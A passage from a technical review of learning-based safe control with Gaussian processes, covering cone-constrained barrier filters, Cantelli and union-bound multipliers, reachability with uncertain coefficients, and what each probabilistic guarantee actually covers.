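Substituting it into the regression formulas shows why it helps. Each entry of $\kappa_*$ is $\kappa_1(x, x_i) + \kappa_2(x, x_i)u_i u$, which is affine in the new action $u$. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of these entries, so it is affine too. The variance starts from $\kappa_1 + \kappa_2u^2$ and subtracts a quadratic expression in the same entries, so it is quadratic in $u$ and equals

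$$s^2(x, u) = \begin{pmatrix}1 & u\end{pmatrix} C(x) \begin{pmatrix}1 \\ u\end{pmatrix}$$

for some matrix $C(x)$ that does not depend on the action. Its square root is a Euclidean length, and the stability constraint becomes a second-order cone constraint. A standard kernel that treats $u$ as one more input would generally make the mean and the standard deviation curve with the action in ways that destroy convexity.

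The multiplier in this controller comes from an error bound designed to hold at all states at once, so it is much larger than a Gaussian quantile.

In simulation, Castañeda and colleagues tested the controller on a 2-kilogram pendulum with a nominal model that assumed 1 kilogram. After seven rounds of data collection and 425 data points, it moved the pendulum almost exactly as a controller with the true model did. A second test used a simplified vehicle with two control inputs, and the nominal model left out friction and skidding. The controller with the nominal model oscillated around the reference path, while the learning controller converged to it. Steps took 10.3 milliseconds on average, within the 20-millisecond control period, but the slowest exceeded it at 20.4 milliseconds.

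The stability constraint in this program includes a slack variable, which lets the solver violate the constraint by some amount in exchange for a penalty. The program therefore always has a solution, but that solution may not satisfy the original condition. This is tolerable for stability, where the result is slower convergence. A safety filter with the same slack could return an unsafe action without any sign of failure.

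### Filters for safety

Khojasteh and colleagues put the learned dynamics into the barrier condition. With $m_h(u)$ and $s_h(u)$ for the mean and standard deviation of its left-hand side, their filter requires

$$m_h(u) \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad m_h(u)^2 \ge k^2 s_h(u)^2.$$

Together these are equivalent to the cone constraint $m_h \ge k s_h$. The squared inequality alone also admits actions whose mean is far below zero, like the false root at 0.98 in the braking example. A solver that receives the squared inequality as an ordinary quadratic constraint cannot rely on convexity. *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics* (Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues, 2020) keeps the square root and obtains a second-order cone program. Its multiplier is the Gaussian quantile, which is 2.326 for 99% probability. Only the safety constraint is strict in this program, and the stability constraint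 has slack.

They also learn all the equations of motion jointly. With $n$ state variables and $m$ actions, the model has $n(m+1)$ unknown functions, and the covariances between them would fill a matrix with $n^2(m+1)^2$ entries. A *matrix-variate Gaussian process* builds this matrix from two small ones: $A$, for covariances between the state variables, and $B$, for covariances between the drift and the effects of the actions. The variance of the barrier quantity then splits into two factors:

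$$s_h^2 = (\nabla h^\top A\,\nabla h)\begin{pmatrix}1 & u^\top\end{pmatrix} B \begin{pmatrix}1 \\ u\end{pmatrix}.$$

For a vehicle with three state variables and two actions, this replaces a matrix of 81 entries with two matrices of 9 entries each. The largest matrix the regression inverts also has $n$ times fewer rows and columns.

The saving depends on the assumption that errors have the same pattern across the state variables whether they come from the drift or from an action, and that the measurement noise shares this pattern. In simulations of a pendulum and a car-like vehicle, Dhiman and colleagues found that the compact model was about as accurate as one with the full matrix and much faster. Dropping the covariances altogether raised the median error.

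They simulated the vehicle with a distance of 12 between its axles while the model initially assumed 1. With $k = 0$, the vehicle hit an obstacle. With $k = 2.326$, it slowed down and turned away. In another simulation, the true distance was 1 and the model assumed 8. Without learning, the margin was too wide and the vehicle got stuck before the gap between two obstacles. Updating the model every 40 steps narrowed the margin enough for the vehicle to pass through. These runs show how the margin affects the vehicle's behavior but give no collision rates.

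A real filter computes an action and then holds it briefly while the state changes. Dhiman and colleagues therefore require the barrier quantity to exceed a small positive number instead of zero, and they calculate how long the machine can hold the action before the quantity could fall to zero. The calculation needs a bound on how sharply the dynamics can vary. In the vehicle simulation, their theoretical bound was orders of magnitude larger than a numerical estimate, so the guaranteed holding time was far shorter than necessary.

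If the designer knows the action's effect exactly, the cone is unnecessary. Gutierrez and Hoagg (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling*, learn only an unknown drift term, so the margin depends on the state but not on the action, and the filter remains a quadratic program. Their main concern is computing time, which grows with the cube of the number of data points when the model is solved from scratch. They update the previous solution instead, so the time grows only with the square. They also keep the number of points fixed by discarding an old point whenever a new one arrives. Some of the points describe the machine's present surroundings, and the rest cover states it may return to. From the second group, the algorithm discards the point most correlated with the other data.

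Their filter also has slack, but in a safer form. The slack multiplies the barrier function, so it can let the machine approach the boundary faster but has no effect at the boundary, where the function is zero.

### When the safety quantity contains products

A motor force changes a robot's velocity at once but its position only later. If $h$ depends on position, $\dot h$ contains the velocity but not the force, and the barrier condition gives the filter nothing to choose. The usual remedy is to differentiate again and require

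$$\ddot h + c_1\dot h + c_0 h \ge 0,$$

with constants $c_0$ and $c_1$ that keep $h$ positive from suitable starting states. The number of differentiations before the action appears is the system's *relative degree*, here two.

With fully learned dynamics, $\dot h = \nabla h^\top f$ is already uncertain. Differentiating it again multiplies its gradient by the uncertain $f$ and $g$, and a product of Gaussians is not Gaussian. The mean is still affine in the action and the variance is still quadratic, so the constraint keeps its cone form, but the Gaussian quantile no longer gives the right probability.

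Khojasteh and colleagues and Dhiman and colleagues replace the quantile with Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with standard deviation $s$. The probability of falling at least $r$ below the mean is at most

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + r^2}.$$

Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $r$ gives $r = ks$ with

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the multiplier is 4.36 instead of 1.645, and for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it is 9.95 instead of 2.326. In the braking example with its original standard deviations, meeting the 5% requirement would take a braking of 3.11 instead of 1.96. Meeting the 1% requirement would take about 300 instead of 2.19, because 9.95 is just below 10, the multiplier at which no braking suffices.

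A designer can often avoid the larger multiplier by building known equations into the model. For example, the rate of change of a pendulum's angle is its angular velocity, whatever its mass or length. If the model includes this fact instead of learning it, $\dot h$ is known, and $\ddot h$ is linear in the angular acceleration, the only uncertain equation. The barrier quantity is then Gaussian again, and the smaller multiplier is exact. Dhiman and colleagues learned both of the pendulum's equations from data and therefore needed the larger multiplier. Gutierrez and Hoagg rule out products of uncertain terms by assuming that the unknown term does not affect the lower-order derivatives of $h$.

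Products also arise when the barrier is uncertain. Long, Dhiman and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Control Synthesis with Uncertain Dynamics and Constraints*, simulated a wheeled robot that estimated the distance to unfamiliar obstacles with a laser scanner. The uncertain gradient of that distance multiplies the uncertain dynamics, so they use Cantelli's inequality as well. They ran each controller 100 times, ten times in each of ten environments, at three levels of sensor noise. These are the shares of runs in which the robot completed its task:

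| Controller | Multiplier $k$ | Noise 1 cm | Noise 2 cm | Noise 5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates treated as exact | 0 | 82% | 65% | 37% |
| Required probability 0.2 | 0.5 | 98% | 92% | 72% |
| Required probability 0.4 | 0.82 | 100% | 97% | 89% |
| Required probability 0.8 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Worst case within error bounds | – | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The required probability applies to one moment at a time, while the results count whole runs, so the two are not directly comparable. A wider margin still has a clear benefit, but in all ten environments the robot strayed further from its reference path with a required probability of 0.8 than with 0.2. The cone program took 10.9 milliseconds per step, compared with 8.6 for the quadratic program without a margin.

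The standard deviations in this experiment came from neural networks, not from the regression formulas. Long and colleagues ran each network many times, switching off a random 5% of its units each time, and used the spread of the outputs. For the dynamics, they kept only the variances and dropped the covariances. At the highest noise level, the actual error in the estimated distance averaged 4.6 centimetres, while the network's estimate was 2.4. A large multiplier can hide this underestimate, but Cantelli's inequality does not correct it, because the inequality assumes the standard deviation is right.

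The printed variance formula has a gap too. For two independent quantities with means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and variances $v_1$ and $v_2$, the product has variance

$$m_1^2v_2 + m_2^2v_1 + v_1v_2.$$

Dhiman and colleagues' formula omits the term that corresponds to $v_1v_2$, and Long and colleagues rely on the same formula. The omission understates the standard deviation of the product by only 1% when both means are 1 and both standard deviations are 0.2, but the formula gives almost no uncertainty when both means are close to zero.

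### When the filter has an admissible action

The eigenvalue test from the previous section has a simple meaning for a barrier filter. Let the vector $c$ contain the mean effect of each action on $\dot h$, and let $C_g$ be the covariance matrix of those effects. If actions can be arbitrarily large and $C_g$ is invertible, some action is sure to satisfy the constraint, whatever the drift, when

$$c^\top C_g^{-1}c > k^2.$$

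For a single action, as in the braking example, the mean effect must be more than $k$ times its standard deviation. Several uncertain actuators can pass the test together even when none passes alone. Suppose two brakes each have a mean effect of twice its standard deviation. Each fails the 1% requirement alone, since 2 is below 2.326. If their errors are independent, the left-hand side is 4 + 4 = 8, which exceeds $2.326^2 = 5.4$, so the two brakes together meet the requirement. If one faulty estimate affects both equally, the second brake does not help.

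In their later paper, Castañeda and colleagues suggest using such conditions to guide data collection while the machine runs. Data about the actions' effects matter most here, because better knowledge of the drift narrows the margin but does not change the test. Gutierrez and Hoagg know the action's effect exactly, so they do not face this uncertainty.

When the program has no solution, Dhiman and colleagues propose handing control to a person or collecting more data. With a correct Gaussian posterior and the exact quantile as the multiplier, having no solution means that no action meets the required probability. If the multiplier comes from Cantelli's inequality instead, the program may have no solution even though some action is safe enough.

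### Planning several steps ahead

A barrier filter checks only the current step and relies on $h$ to account for the future. *Model predictive control* instead plans a sequence of actions, carries out the first and then plans again. This is the setting of the 2025 review by Scampicchio and colleagues. The controller can make a car brake early because the plan includes the wall, but it needs the distribution of states several steps ahead.

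Long and colleagues contrast their filter with an earlier example of this approach, *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger, 2017). That controller can optimise performance over a longer horizon, but it requires discrete time steps and a convex approximation of the safety constraints. It adds a learned correction to a nominal model and approximates the state at each future step by a Gaussian with mean $m_t$ and covariance $S_t$. In its simplest form, the calculation is

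$$m_{t+1} = F(m_t, u_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = J_t S_t J_t^\top + Q_t,$$

where $F$ is the mean prediction of the combined model, $J_t$ is its matrix of derivatives with respect to the state, and $Q_t$ is the covariance of the model error and noise at that step. The constraint again keeps $k$ standard deviations from the limit.

This resembles the one-step constraint, but the problem is no longer convex because the later means and covariances generally depend nonlinearly on the earlier actions. The controller can calculate the covariances along the previous plan and hold them fixed, but the resulting margin can be too small once the actions change, as it was in the braking example. The state is also no longer Gaussian, and the calculation only approximates it as Gaussian by replacing a curved function with a straight line at every step.

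The earlier two-step example, whose final state is $\theta^2$ for a Gaussian $\theta$ with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, shows how much probability this can cost. Three ways of calculating the 1% limit give:

| Calculation | Standard deviation | Calculated limit | True probability of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mean and variance, Gaussian shape assumed | 0.404 | 1.98 | 2.1% |
| Linearised, same $\theta$ at both steps | 0.400 | 1.93 | 2.6% |
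| Linearised, new $\theta$ at each step | 0.283 | 1.66 | 7.5% |

The straight-line approximation and the Gaussian shape together raise the probability from 1% to 2.6%. Treating the fixed coefficient as fresh noise raises it to 7.5%. Hewing and colleagues (2019) and Ridderbusch and colleagues found this mistake in standard methods. A more accurate linearisation would not remove the error, because the recursion for $S_t$ leaves out the fact that the same unknown $\theta$ acts at both steps. A designer can include this fact by adding $\theta$ to the state as a constant, which gives the second row of the table.

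## One action, all states or a whole run: which probability the margin bounds

In the braking example, a multiplier of 2.326 keeps the chance of exceeding the limit at 1% for one decision. A controller that acts every 20 milliseconds makes 100 such decisions in two seconds, and a program that computes a safe set relies on the model at thousands of states. If each decision or state has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure can be far higher than 1%. That chance, and therefore the multiplier the designer needs, depends on how the errors are related.

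### One condition at one decision

A margin with multiplier $k = \Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$ bounds the probability of violating one linear condition at the action the controller takes. This probability is computed from the posterior distribution of the model's coefficients given the data. For example, a particular car's brakes are either strong enough or too weak, and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ means that at most 1% of the posterior probability lies on coefficient values for which they are too weak.

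If the posterior is correct, a controller can compare many actions before it picks one without needing a larger multiplier. The data determine which action the search picks, and given those data the coefficients still have their Gaussian posterior, so the condition fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) uses this argument to bound the error at every input its algorithm chooses, without covering the inputs it passes over.

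The argument depends on the prior. Suppose ten actions would each slightly exceed the limit, and the controller measures each once with Gaussian noise. It has no prior knowledge and accepts an action if the measured value lies at least 2.326 standard deviations inside the limit. Each action has about a 1% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes and the controller takes an unsafe action is 9.6%. With a correct prior, the 1% is right on average over the situations the prior describes, but it can be wrong for a particular one.

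### Every linear condition at once

Sometimes one margin has to hold for all weights $a$ simultaneously. Let $\theta$ have $d$ uncertain coefficients, and measure their errors in standard deviations:

$$\xi = \Sigma^{-1/2}(\theta - \mu).$$

The entries of $\xi$ are independent standard Gaussians. The sum of their squares, $\|\xi\|^2$, therefore follows a chi-square distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. Define the radius

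$$\beta = \sqrt{\chi^2_{d,\,1-\delta}}$$

as the square root of that distribution's $(1-\delta)$-quantile. Then $\|\xi\| \le \beta$ with probability $1-\delta$, which means that the true coefficients lie in an ellipsoid around $\mu$, the confidence ellipsoid.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. If the coefficients are in the ellipsoid, every choice of weights satisfies

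$$\theta^\top a = \mu^\top a + \xi^\top \Sigma^{1/2}a \le \mu^\top a + \beta\,\|\Sigma^{1/2}a\|.$$

This is the familiar margin with $\beta$ in place of $k$. A single event of probability $1-\delta$ covers infinitely many conditions, because they all depend on the same $\theta$. A smaller multiplier would not be enough, because whenever $\|\xi\|$ exceeds the multiplier, the inequality fails for weights $a$ for which $\Sigma^{1/2}a$ points along $\xi$.

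For $\delta = 0.1$, the radius is 2.50 with three coefficients, 3.26 with six and 9.37 with 72, while a single one-sided condition needs 1.28. The radius grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$ for large $d$. In the braking example, which has two coefficients, covering every linear condition simultaneously with 99% probability raises the multiplier from 2.326 to 3.03 and the braking from 2.19 to 2.46, compared with covering one condition.

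### A safe set computed from uncertain coefficients

Liu and colleagues need a bound of this kind because they compute a whole safe set in advance. Their method is *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*. It starts from a function $\ell(x)$ that is negative in the unsafe region and calculates a value $V(x,t)$, the lowest $\ell$ that the system reaches within time $t$ under the best possible control. The safe set contains the states where $V \ge 0$. The value solves a partial differential equation into which the dynamics enter only through the *Hamiltonian*,

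$$H(x,p) = \max_u\; p^\top f(x,u),$$

where $p$ is the gradient of $V$. The Hamiltonian is the fastest rate at which any action can raise the value.

The dynamics are linear in the unknown coefficients, with known features of the state and action. For each $x$ and $p$, the rate $p^\top f$ is therefore $\theta^\top a(u)$, where the weights $a(u)$ are products of the features and the entries of $p$. Subtracting the margin gives a lower bound that Liu and colleagues call the *parametric data-driven Hamiltonian*:

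$$\hat H(x,p) = \max_u\;\Big(\mu^\top a(u) - \beta\,\|\Sigma^{1/2}a(u)\|\Big).$$

If $\theta$ lies in the ellipsoid, $\hat H$ is at most $H$ for every state and every gradient. A lower Hamiltonian produces a lower value everywhere, and therefore a smaller safe set. The computed set therefore lies inside the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$.

With the smaller multiplier of 1.28, the bound would hold with 90% probability at each state separately. But different values of $\theta$ could make it fail at different states, and one failure can be enough to put an unsafe state into the set.

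For control-affine dynamics, evaluating $\hat H$ is a second-order cone program:

$$\max_{u,\,s}\;\; c^\top u + \alpha - \beta s \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|Mu + r\| \le s.$$

Here $c^\top u + \alpha$ is the mean rate and $Mu + r$ is the vector whose length is the standard deviation. The solver makes $s$ as small as the constraint allows, so $s$ equals the standard deviation at the optimum. Unlike the safety filters in the previous section, this program always has a solution, because the margin lowers the objective instead of restricting the action. Poor data make the safe set smaller.

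An earlier method by some of the same researchers required a limit on how sharply the dynamics can change, and its bound loosened with distance from the data. The parametric version avoids both problems because measurements in one place improve the coefficients everywhere, but the designer must know the features.

The example with six unknown coefficients and a forbidden disc used $\beta = 3.26$ on a grid of 22,801 states. Dividing the 10% equally among the grid points would have required a multiplier of about 4.45 and covered only one gradient at each point. Liu and colleagues chose the true coefficients from inside the ellipsoid, so this example could not measure how often the ellipsoid misses them.

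Their second example is a simulated lunar lander with six state variables and three thrusters, which has to stay within limits on position, speed, tilt and rotation for four seconds. The model has six equations with 12 features each, so Liu and colleagues used the radius for 72 unknown coefficients, which is 9.37. But the only unknowns were three ratios of thrust to mass or inertia, and every coefficient was either a known constant or a known multiple of one of these ratios. The radius for three unknowns is 2.50, so the margin was almost four times as wide as the 90% guarantee required. Under the assumed posterior, the chance that three Gaussian errors fall outside a radius of 9.37 is less than one in a quadrillion.

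A grid over six state variables would be too large, so they trained a neural network to approximate the value function. A second network, trained with the true Hamiltonian, served as a reference. They simulated 1,000 runs from starting states that each network classified as safe:

| Hamiltonian used in training | Runs that stayed within the limits |
|---|---|
| Lower bound from data | 981 of 1,000 |
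| True Hamiltonian | 946 of 1,000 |

The reference controller had no parameter uncertainty, so its 54 failures must come mainly from errors in the network. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the networks do not inherit the guarantee. The wide margin may have absorbed some of the network error in the first row, but the comparison can't establish this because the training and the starting states also differed. The first network trained on four times as many samples per step and had an extra penalty near the position limits.

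The result of 981 out of 1,000 also doesn't test the 90% guarantee, which concerns uncertainty about the coefficients. All the runs used the same true coefficients, and the prior was centred exactly on the true ratios. Testing the guarantee would require drawing new coefficients from the prior many times, collecting data for each draw and counting how often the computed set was too large.

### Unknown functions instead of unknown coefficients

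A Gaussian process usually corresponds to infinitely many coefficients, so the chi-square radius would be infinite. A bound that holds for all inputs therefore has to use the smoothness of the function or restrict the inputs.

Srinivas and colleagues prove several bounds of the form $|f(x) - m(x)| \le k_t\,s(x)$, where $m$ and $s$ are the posterior mean and standard deviation before measurement $t$. They developed the bounds for algorithms that search for the maximum of an unknown function, but control papers have adopted them. The simplest ones assume that the function really is a random draw from the prior. For the inputs the algorithm chooses, the multiplier is

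$$k_t = \sqrt{2\ln\frac{\pi^2t^2}{6\delta}},$$

and for all inputs in a finite set $D$ it is

$$k_t = \sqrt{2\ln\frac{|D|\,\pi^2t^2}{6\delta}}.$$

The factor $\pi^2t^2/6$ extends the guarantee to an endless run in which the posterior changes after every measurement. Step $t$ receives a share $6/(\pi^2t^2)$ of the total $\delta$. The shares sum to one, starting at 61% for the first step and shrinking with each later step.

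If the inputs form a continuous region, Srinivas and colleagues lay a grid over it, make the grid finer as $t$ grows, and use a bound on the function's slope to limit how much the function can change between grid points. This requires a smooth enough kernel, such as the squared exponential. It doesn't work for the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck kernel, whose random functions are too jagged to have a slope.

Their other setting makes no assumption that the function is random. It is fixed but unknown, and the designer knows a limit on its *norm*, a measure of size and roughness that depends on the kernel. The measurement noise doesn't have to be Gaussian but must have mean zero and a known maximum. The proof again starts with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the error at any input by $s(x)$ times one number that is the same for all inputs. The rest of the proof bounds that number and gives

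$$k_t = \sqrt{2\|f\|^2 + 300\,\gamma_t\ln^3(t/\delta)}.$$

Here $\|f\|$ is the norm, and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements could provide about the function.

The multipliers for $\delta = 0.01$ are very different:

| What the bound covers | $t = 1$ | $t = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random function, chosen inputs only | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Random function, all 1,000 points of a grid | 4.9 | 6.5 |
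| Fixed function, every input, with $\gamma_t = 1$ | over 170 | over 480 |

The assumptions behind the last row are not simply weaker than those behind the first two. A random draw from a Gaussian process with a common smooth kernel has an infinite norm with probability one, because it is rougher than any function of finite norm. A proof for one setting therefore does not apply to the other. Scampicchio and colleagues note that bounds based on the norm become less useful as the kernel gets smoother, since fewer functions have a finite norm. Where safety has to hold robustly with a stated probability, they still recommend bounds that don't rely on a prior.

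Castañeda and colleagues use the fixed-function multiplier in the cone constraint of their stability controller. For their pendulum test, with 425 data points and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives a multiplier above 470 even if $\gamma_t$ is only 1. In a safety filter with a multiplier that large, a single action would be guaranteed to provide a solution only if its mean effect were more than 470 times its standard deviation. The designer must also supply the limit on the norm, which is usually unknown. Castañeda and colleagues suggest finding it by trial and error, but too low a value invalidates the proof.

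Researchers have since tightened the constants. In a safe-control benchmark with $\delta = 0.001$, *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compares a new bound with two older ones, and the controller succeeded least often with Abbasi-Yadkori's 2013 bound. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) proves a bound for all inputs and any number of measurements with a model that needs less computation, but the bound still requires a known limit on the norm and adds a term for that model's error. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) points out that replacing the proved multiplier with a constant such as 2, as many programmers do, forfeits the guarantee.

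### A hundred decisions in a row

Suppose a controller keeps 2.326 standard deviations from the limit at every step, and all the errors come from new noise at each step. If the errors are independent and each step has the full 1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in 100 steps is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

The usual remedy is the *union bound*, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. To keep the total at 1% over 100 steps, the designer allows 0.01% per step, which requires a multiplier of 3.72.

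| Number of decisions | Chance of a violation with $k = 2.326$, independent errors | $k$ for a total of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.33 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 3.09 |
| 100 | 63% | 3.72 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 4.26 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 4.75 |

The multiplier rises slowly because the tail of a Gaussian falls quickly. An hour of decisions at 50 per second would need a multiplier of only about 5.3. But the designer then relies on the Gaussian shape at probabilities of about 6 in 100 million, which few data sets can check.

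*Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong, 2018) applies the union bound to whole pieces of a run. Its program learns how a fuel-injection system behaves by varying the engine speed and an actuator signal in short ramps, while the pressure must stay below 18 megapascals. For each ramp of five points, the program uses the full covariance matrix to estimate the probability that all five are safe. To limit the risk over $N$ ramps to $\delta$, it must accept only ramps whose risk is below $\delta/N$. For 250 ramps and a total of 1%, that is 0.004% per ramp. The paper's 250-ramp test allowed a risk of at least 50% per ramp, which is too high for the union bound to guarantee anything. This was acceptable because the equipment stopped a ramp when the pressure reached the limit.

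The union bound's total is also conservative for a barrier filter, because a machine far from the boundary can briefly violate the barrier condition without leaving the safe set.

### Errors that last for the whole run

Parameter errors persist from one step to the next. Suppose the car's speed sensor bias and brake strength are unknown but constant, with the same standard deviations as before. If the car faces the same limit and brakes by the same amount each time, it either stays within the limit at all 100 decisions or exceeds it at all of them. The probability of exceeding the limit at least once is therefore 1%, the same as for one decision.

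If the amount of braking varies, the two errors matter in different proportions at different decisions. Measured in standard deviations, the weights are $(0.2, -0.1u)$. As $u$ increases from zero, their direction sweeps through a quarter of a circle. The chance that the error exceeds $k$ standard deviations for at least one amount of braking is

$$1 - \Phi(k) + \tfrac14 e^{-k^2/2}.$$

The last term is the probability that $\xi$ points into that quarter and is longer than $k$. The rest is the probability that $\xi$ points outside the quarter but extends further than $k$ along one of its edges. For $k = 2.326$, the total is 2.7%, however many decisions the run contains. A 99% guarantee for the whole run requires $k = 2.70$.

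| What must hold with 99% probability | Multiplier | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | 2.33 | 2.19 |
| Any number of decisions, constant errors | 2.70 | 2.33 |
| Every linear condition on the two coefficients | 3.03 | 2.46 |
| 100 decisions, independent errors | 3.72 | 2.77 |

Most machines have both kinds of error. If half the variance comes from a constant error and half from noise that is independent at each step, the chance of at least one violation in 100 steps with $k = 2.326$ is about 23%. A designer who doesn't know the proportions can use the union bound, which is valid for any dependence between the steps.

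In all these cases, a controller that uses its full 1% violation probability at each step breaks the limit once per 100 decisions on average. With independent errors, these violations are spread over 63% of the runs. With a constant error and constant braking, they all fall in 1% of the runs, which break the limit at all 100 steps. The average share of time steps with a violation is 1% either way, so an experimenter has to count the runs with a violation to see the difference. Extreme errors that cluster in time affect the two counts similarly.

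A more precise method calculates the risk of a planned path from the dependence between its points. Tebbe, Zimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning*, use the Borell–TIS inequality. Let $X_t$ be the error at point $t$ of the path, with mean zero and a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$, and let $m$ be the median of the largest error along the path. Then

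$$\Pr\big[\max_t X_t > m + r\big] \le 1 - \Phi(r/\sigma).$$

The largest error on the path has a tail no heavier than that of a single Gaussian shifted by $m$, so a distance of $m + 2.326\,\sigma$ limits the risk to 1%. If the same error applies at every point, $m$ is zero and the multiplier is 2.326, as for one decision. For 100 independent errors, $m$ is $2.46\,\sigma$ and the multiplier is 4.79, which is more conservative than the 3.72 from the union bound. The inequality therefore helps most on smooth paths, where neighbouring errors are nearly equal.

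Its main advantage is speed. Estimating a risk of 0.1% by simulation takes thousands of random paths because so few fail, whereas a modest number is enough to estimate a median. In a one-dimensional example with 50 points, Tebbe and colleagues found the bound close to the result of a million simulated paths. In another example, their program completed up to 6.5 times as many learning steps in the same time as one using plain simulation. Both the speed and the precision assume that the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates are correct.

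### Separate budgets for separate errors

The union bound can also divide the risk between sources of error instead of time steps. In *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*, Leung and Paré (2025) learn a machine's energy function from data and treat the machine's structure, its friction and the effect of the action as known. (This energy is also called the Hamiltonian, but it is not the $H$ of reachability.) The safety calculation uses the energy twice. The barrier function subtracts a multiple of the kinetic energy from the distance to the boundary, so a faster machine must stay farther away, and the machine's drift depends on the slope of the energy.

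Each use gets its own risk budget. The first, $\eta_1$, is the allowed probability that the true energy leaves a band around its estimate at one or more states. The filter evaluates the barrier at the worst-case energy in the band. The second, $\eta_2$, is the allowed probability that the true drift leaves an ellipsoid around its estimate at one or more states. The filter uses the worst-case drift in the ellipsoid, which again subtracts a multiple of a standard deviation. Since the action's effect is known, the filter only needs to solve a quadratic program.

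If the truth lies in both regions and the filter always finds an admissible action, the barrier condition holds at every moment and the machine stays safe forever. By the union bound, the probability of this is at least $1 - (\eta_1 + \eta_2)$, even though the two errors come from the same learned function and are surely dependent. The bound does not depend on the length of the run because one unknown energy function governs the whole run, so the argument would fail if there were fresh noise at every step.

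In simulations of a weight on a spring, Leung and Paré compared two budgets of 5% each with two of 50% each. The 5% budgets guarantee safety with at least 90% probability. The 50% budgets add up to 100%, so they guarantee nothing, although the filter still kept the system within its limits in the run they show.

They also repeated the learning and filtering many times over a grid of budgets, with 20 noisy observations each time. The share of runs with a violation rose with the total budget and was more sensitive to the energy budget than to the drift budget. To lower the risk in this system, a designer would therefore do better to tighten the energy band first. Each repetition drew new measurement noise but kept the same weight and spring. The experiment therefore measured the risk for one system, while the guarantee averages over all the systems that are plausible under the posterior.

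The theorem assumes that the designer has a radius for the drift ellipsoid that works at all states together. As a starting point for one state, Leung and Paré suggest $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\eta_2)}$, which is 2.45 for a budget of 5%. This equals the chi-square radius only when there are two state variables, as in the spring example. A robot arm with two joints has four state variables, so an ellipsoid of radius 2.45 would contain the true drift at one state with probability 80% instead of 95%. The correct radius for one state would be 3.08, and covering all states together generally requires a larger one.

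## Heavy-tailed, skewed and correlated errors: what the mathematics allows

The braking example used the multiplier 2.326 because it assumed Gaussian errors. Suppose instead that the designer has the right mean and covariance but the errors do not follow a bell curve. The safety quantity $\theta^\top a(u)$ still has mean $m(u)$ and standard deviation $s(u)$, because those formulas hold for every distribution with a finite variance. Only the shape of the standardised error changes:

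$$z = \frac{\theta^\top a(u) - m(u)}{s(u)}.$$

The standardized variable $z$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the limit holds when $z \le (b - m)/s$. If the designer can find a number $k$ that $z$ exceeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the constraint is $m + ks \le b$, as before. For any fixed $k \ge 0$, this is still a second-order cone constraint, so the same solver can handle it.

### A multiplier for any shape

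Filters for products of uncertain terms take their multiplier from Cantelli's inequality, which has a short proof. If $z \ge k$, then $(z+t)^2 \ge (k+t)^2$ for every $t \ge 0$. The average of $(z+t)^2$ is $1 + t^2$, and a quantity that is never negative exceeds a level with probability at most its average divided by that level. Therefore

$$\Pr[z \ge k] \le \frac{1+t^2}{(k+t)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = 1/k$, where it equals $1/(1+k^2)$. This is the bound behind the earlier multiplier $k = \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$.

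No smaller multiplier works for every shape. Let $z$ equal $k$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and $-1/k$ otherwise, which gives it mean 0 and variance 1. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the error is 9.95 standard deviations 1% of the time and about −0.1 otherwise. With a smaller multiplier, an error of this type could land just past the margin with a probability slightly above 1%. Brakes that nearly always work as expected but occasionally fail badly would have errors of roughly this shape.

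The construction also works for a vector of coefficients if the jump is along the direction $\Sigma^{1/2}a(u)$. An action therefore satisfies the cone constraint with this multiplier exactly when it meets the chance constraint for every distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Küçükyavuz and Jiang credit this theorem to El Ghaoui and colleagues, and add that Calafiore and El Ghaoui also found it, as did Wagner. Comden, Zamzam and Bernstein (2021), in *Data-Driven Moment-Based Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Optimization*, warn that the guarantee can fail if the designer replaces the true mean and covariance with estimates from data.

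The theorem covers a wide range of distributions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of methods for planning under an uncertain distribution, notes that distributions with the same mean and covariance can have very different shapes. A designer who can rule out some of these shapes can use a smaller multiplier.

### What knowledge of the shape is worth

If the error is symmetric, it is as likely to be above $k$ as below $-k$. Chebyshev's inequality limits the sum of the two probabilities to $1/k^2$, so each is at most $1/(2k^2)$ and the multiplier becomes $1/\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. Madani, Lisser and Toffano (2026) prove complex-number versions of this result and the result for distributions of any shape in *Distributionally Robust Complex Chance-Constrained Optimization*.

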